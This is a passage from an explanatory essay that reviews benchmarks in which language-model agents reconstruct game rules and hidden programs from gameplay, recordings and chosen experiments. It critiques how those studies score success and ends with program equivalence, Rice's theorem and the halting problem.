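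The score also counts only how many reference rules the copy contains. An invented rule lowers the score only if the judge notices that it breaks a listed one. If a program had all of DOOM's rules but also made enemies appear whenever the player shot in an empty room, as GameNGen sometimes does, it could still score 100. The reference list also includes rules about appearance and board layout, so 67.4 doesn't measure only game mechanics.

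Qiao and colleagues conclude from the scores that appearance is easier to reproduce than mechanics. The three scales aren't directly comparable, though, because they use different checklists and only two of them give half marks. For Claude Opus 4.8, half marks can't explain the gap. Even if every item short of a full match got half marks, an average of 93.1 would require full marks on at least

2 × 93.1 − 100 = 86.2%

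of the items, well above the 67.4% of rules it implemented. For GPT-5.5 the same calculation gives only 25.6%, below its 39.4% for implemented rules, so half marks alone could account for its gap. In both cases the appearance checklist may simply contain easier items.

The label "Faithful" overstates how closely a copy must match the original. A copy needs to score at least 60 for appearance and at least 50 for mechanism, which is the average of the scores for stated and implemented rules. Claude Opus 4.8 met both thresholds in 88% of tasks. Its average mechanism score is 60.8, well above the threshold, even though its code lacks about a third of the reference rules.

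The choice of games helps the agents too. Qiao and colleagues built every level so that a player can discover all its rules through a finite number of visible interactions. Ordinary programs may contain rules that a player would almost never trigger, such as DOOM's typed code for walking through walls. Many of the games are also famous, so a model that recognises *Sokoban* in the first screenshot may already know most of what it needs. The instructions forbid the agent to assume rules from memory, but nothing enforces this. Changing a familiar rule, such as letting the player pull boxes as well as push them, would show whether the agent had relied on what it observed in this particular game.

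### Rules that the recordings never test

A learner that can't play the original has to work from recordings. *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn, 2026) gave language models recordings of nine games. Each recording had at most ten frames, written as grids of words such as "wall" and "box", along with the player's actions. The models had to write the rules in the Video Game Description Language, a compact format that lists a game's objects, what happens when two of them touch, and how the game ends.

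The models either wrote the rules directly or first wrote a causal model, which sets out what influences what, and then translated it into rules. Four language models served as judges. Each saw the true rules and both attempts, without being told how each was produced, and picked the better attempt. Every judge preferred the causal route more often, in 52% to 81% of cases. The 81% comes from Qwen3-8B judging its own output. On the same output, each of the other three judges preferred the causal route in 66.7% of cases.

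These preferences show which attempt is closer to the truth, but both may still be wrong. The study's other two measures compare texts, and none of the three involves running the generated game. When Qwen3-8B had only the recordings, its rules scored 0.653 for similarity to the true file by the causal route and 0.563 by the direct one, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers supplied the file with only the collision rules and ending conditions removed, the scores rose to 0.939 and 0.955, but much of that text was already correct before the model wrote anything. A wrong condition in one rule can leave such a score almost unchanged, and a correct program that is worded differently can score low.

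The other text measure has the further weakness that it compares descriptions Qwen3-8B writes from the two sets of rules, and these can be wrong. For *Brainman*, a maze game with keys and doors, an expert described the gems as items to collect for points, but Qwen3-8B, given the true rules, described them as enemies that kill the player.

Ten frames of *Brainman* may also show little of how the game works. When the player pushes a key, it slides until it hits something, and if it hits a door, both disappear. If no key reaches a door in the recording, the frames fit a game in which doors can't be opened. Jiwatode and colleagues suggest that models confused two digging games in a separate test for a similar reason, because the recordings may not have included the events in which the games differ.

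A longer session can leave the same kind of gap. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) inferred rules from a single session of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. A language model controlled the player, with no goal except to discover how the game works. For each change in the game's state, a language model then wrote a small Python rule with a condition and an effect. The team had rebuilt Crafter to make the whole state available as text, so the study tests whether a system can learn rules from a known state, without having to recover hidden state from pictures.

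One of the learned rules lets the player make a stone pickaxe under this condition:

```
action == "Make Stone Pickaxe" and wood >= 1 and stone >= 1
```

In Crafter, the player must also be near a table. If every successful attempt in the session took place beside one, the recording doesn't show that the table matters, though a single attempt in an open field would. Readable code has a clear advantage over a network's weights here, because someone who knows Crafter can spot the missing condition without running a test.

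### How much chosen experiments help

Letting the learner choose experiments should close such gaps. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helped in practice. The hidden programs are computer players for five games, including poker and BattleSnake, in which snakes compete for food. The learner already knows the game and has to work out how the player makes its decisions.

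There are 75 of these programs, all written by language models and between 29 and 443 lines long. In each of five rounds, the learner watches the hidden player face 20 opponents. It can also write up to five opponents of its own, designed to provoke revealing moves. It can't place the hidden player in a state of its choice, as a tester with an emulator could. It then submits a program, and the researchers compare that program's actions with the hidden player's in the same situations, taken from games held out for the test. The score is

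Δ = 1 − D_min / D₀,

where D₀ is the average difference between the hidden player's actions and those of a simple starting program, and D_min is the smallest average difference that the learner reached in any round.

The twelve models reduced the starting difference by 34% to 72%. These figures are a little high because they use the best round. Depending on the model, 16% to 55% of attempts ended with a program worse than an earlier one.

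GPT-5's work on a BattleSnake player follows the five steps closely. The hidden snake moved up when the simple rule "move towards the nearest food" predicted a move left. GPT-5 hypothesized that the snake chose vertical moves when two directions were equally good, and looked for a position in which a vertical and a horizontal move would both bring it closer to food. Its next program avoided unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and broke ties vertically.

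To isolate the effect of the experiments, Rahmani and colleagues ran four models on all five games with and without them. On a scale from 0 to 1, experiments reduced the average difference by only 0.013. Results for the 20 combinations of model and game had a standard deviation of 0.046, which gives a standard error of about

0.046 / √20 ≈ 0.010,

so the average gain could easily be chance. The paper counts an improvement in 16 of the 20 combinations, but its own table lists worse results with experiments in five, which leaves 15 at most. DeepSeek v4 Pro is the exception. It improved in all five games, by 0.052 on average.

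These results don't show that experiments are useless for recovering a program. Even without them, the learner saw 20 varied opponents per round, which may already have revealed most of the hidden player's habits. GPT-5.4-mini also often submitted an opponent that did nothing, which can't show how the hidden player reacts to a threat.

### Weighing candidate programs

When several candidates fit the evidence about equally well, a learner can keep them all and give each a weight. Khan and colleagues do this with their Crafter rules. If rule i gives the value v a probability φᵢ(v) and has weight θᵢ, the combined prediction is

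p(v) ∝ ∏ᵢ φᵢ(v)^θᵢ,

where the product covers only the rules whose conditions hold and that predict this part of the state. Suppose one rule gives a zombie an 80% chance of stepping towards the player and a 20% chance of staying put, and another gives 40% and 60%. If both have a weight of 1, the combined chance of a step towards the player is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%.

If the other rule's weight falls to zero, the chance returns to 80%. The computer sets the weights to make the recorded changes as probable as possible, which pushes the weights of bad rules towards zero.

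For the test, the team mixed the true next state with 6 to 10 altered states that break a rule of the game, for example by letting the player make a tool without the materials. The weighted rules gave the true state the highest probability in 18.7% of cases, compared with 13.0% for the same rules without fitted weights and 8.5% for random guessing. The average of 1 divided by the true state's rank was 0.479. In the cases where the true state didn't come first, this average must therefore have been

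(0.479 − 0.187) / (1 − 0.187) ≈ 0.36,

which means that it typically came second or third. The program had learned something about the game, but in about four cases out of five it failed to put the real outcome ahead of every forbidden one.

It did better than the fitting method of PoE-World, the earlier system of small programmed rules, in 16 of 23 scenarios. In three planning tests with two plans each, it also ranked higher the plan that did better in the real game, for instance making a sword before fighting zombies. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

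Another approach is to write several complete programs and keep the best. Rahmani and colleagues tried this as a comparison method, with five programs per hidden player and the score

s = −10D − 0.01c,

where D is the average difference from the hidden player's actions and c is the length of the program in hundreds of lines. An extra hundred lines cost as much as an increase of 0.001 in D, so length decides only between programs that fit almost equally well. That caution is sensible. "The chest always opens" is a shorter rule than the one with the key, and a strong preference for short programs could favour it even after a few recordings had contradicted it.

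For GPT-5, keeping the best of five programs left an average difference of 0.23, compared with 0.15 for revising one program over five rounds with experiments. But the five programs were based on a single round of observed games, so this doesn't show that selection is worse than revision given the same evidence.

### Same behaviour, different code

A program can pass every test and still differ from the original's code, as the list program differs from the flag program. Anyone can make more versions that behave the same by renaming variables, splitting functions or adding an unused value. Rahmani and colleagues therefore regard a recovered program as one of a group of programs that behave alike. Tests of behaviour can't support the strongest of the five claims, that the copy is the same program as the original, however readable the copy is.

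Some of a copy's structure may also come from the task. Qiao and colleagues require every piece on the board to be a separate element of the web page and the state to be in one global object, so finding this organisation in a copy is no evidence that the original shares it.

Having the source code of both programs makes it possible to prove that they behave alike, which black-box tests can't do without extra assumptions. Suppose the flag program and a rewritten version each have at most twenty states. A checker starts with the pair of starting states, applies each of the six actions to both programs, compares the frames and notes any new pair of states. It repeats this for every new pair until none are left. There are at most 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, so 2,400 comparisons are enough to show whether the programs behave alike for action sequences of any length.

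This search would never end with the list program, because the list keeps growing. The proof instead uses the fact that the flag is True exactly when the list contains the step up from cell 2, so the two checks at the chest always agree.

No automatic method can settle such questions for all programs. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on what a program does and not on how its code is written, such as behaving exactly like the key-and-chest game. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

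This is because an algorithm for deciding it would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for every program. To see the connection, take any program P and build a modified key-and-chest game. After the player's nth action, the game runs P from the beginning for n steps. If P finishes within those steps, the chest opens without a key. Otherwise, the normal rules apply.

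The modified game behaves exactly like the original unless P finishes. If P finishes after a million steps, for example, a player without the key can open the chest after a million actions. A checker that could always determine whether a program behaves like the original could therefore also determine whether P finishes, and no method can do that for every P.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, like the one for the flag and the list. Strictly speaking, it also doesn't apply to a computer with fixed memory, which has only finitely many states. But 4 megabytes of memory can be in 2^33,554,432 states, far too many to check one by one. If the original's source code is lost, the copy can be compared with the original only through black-box tests.
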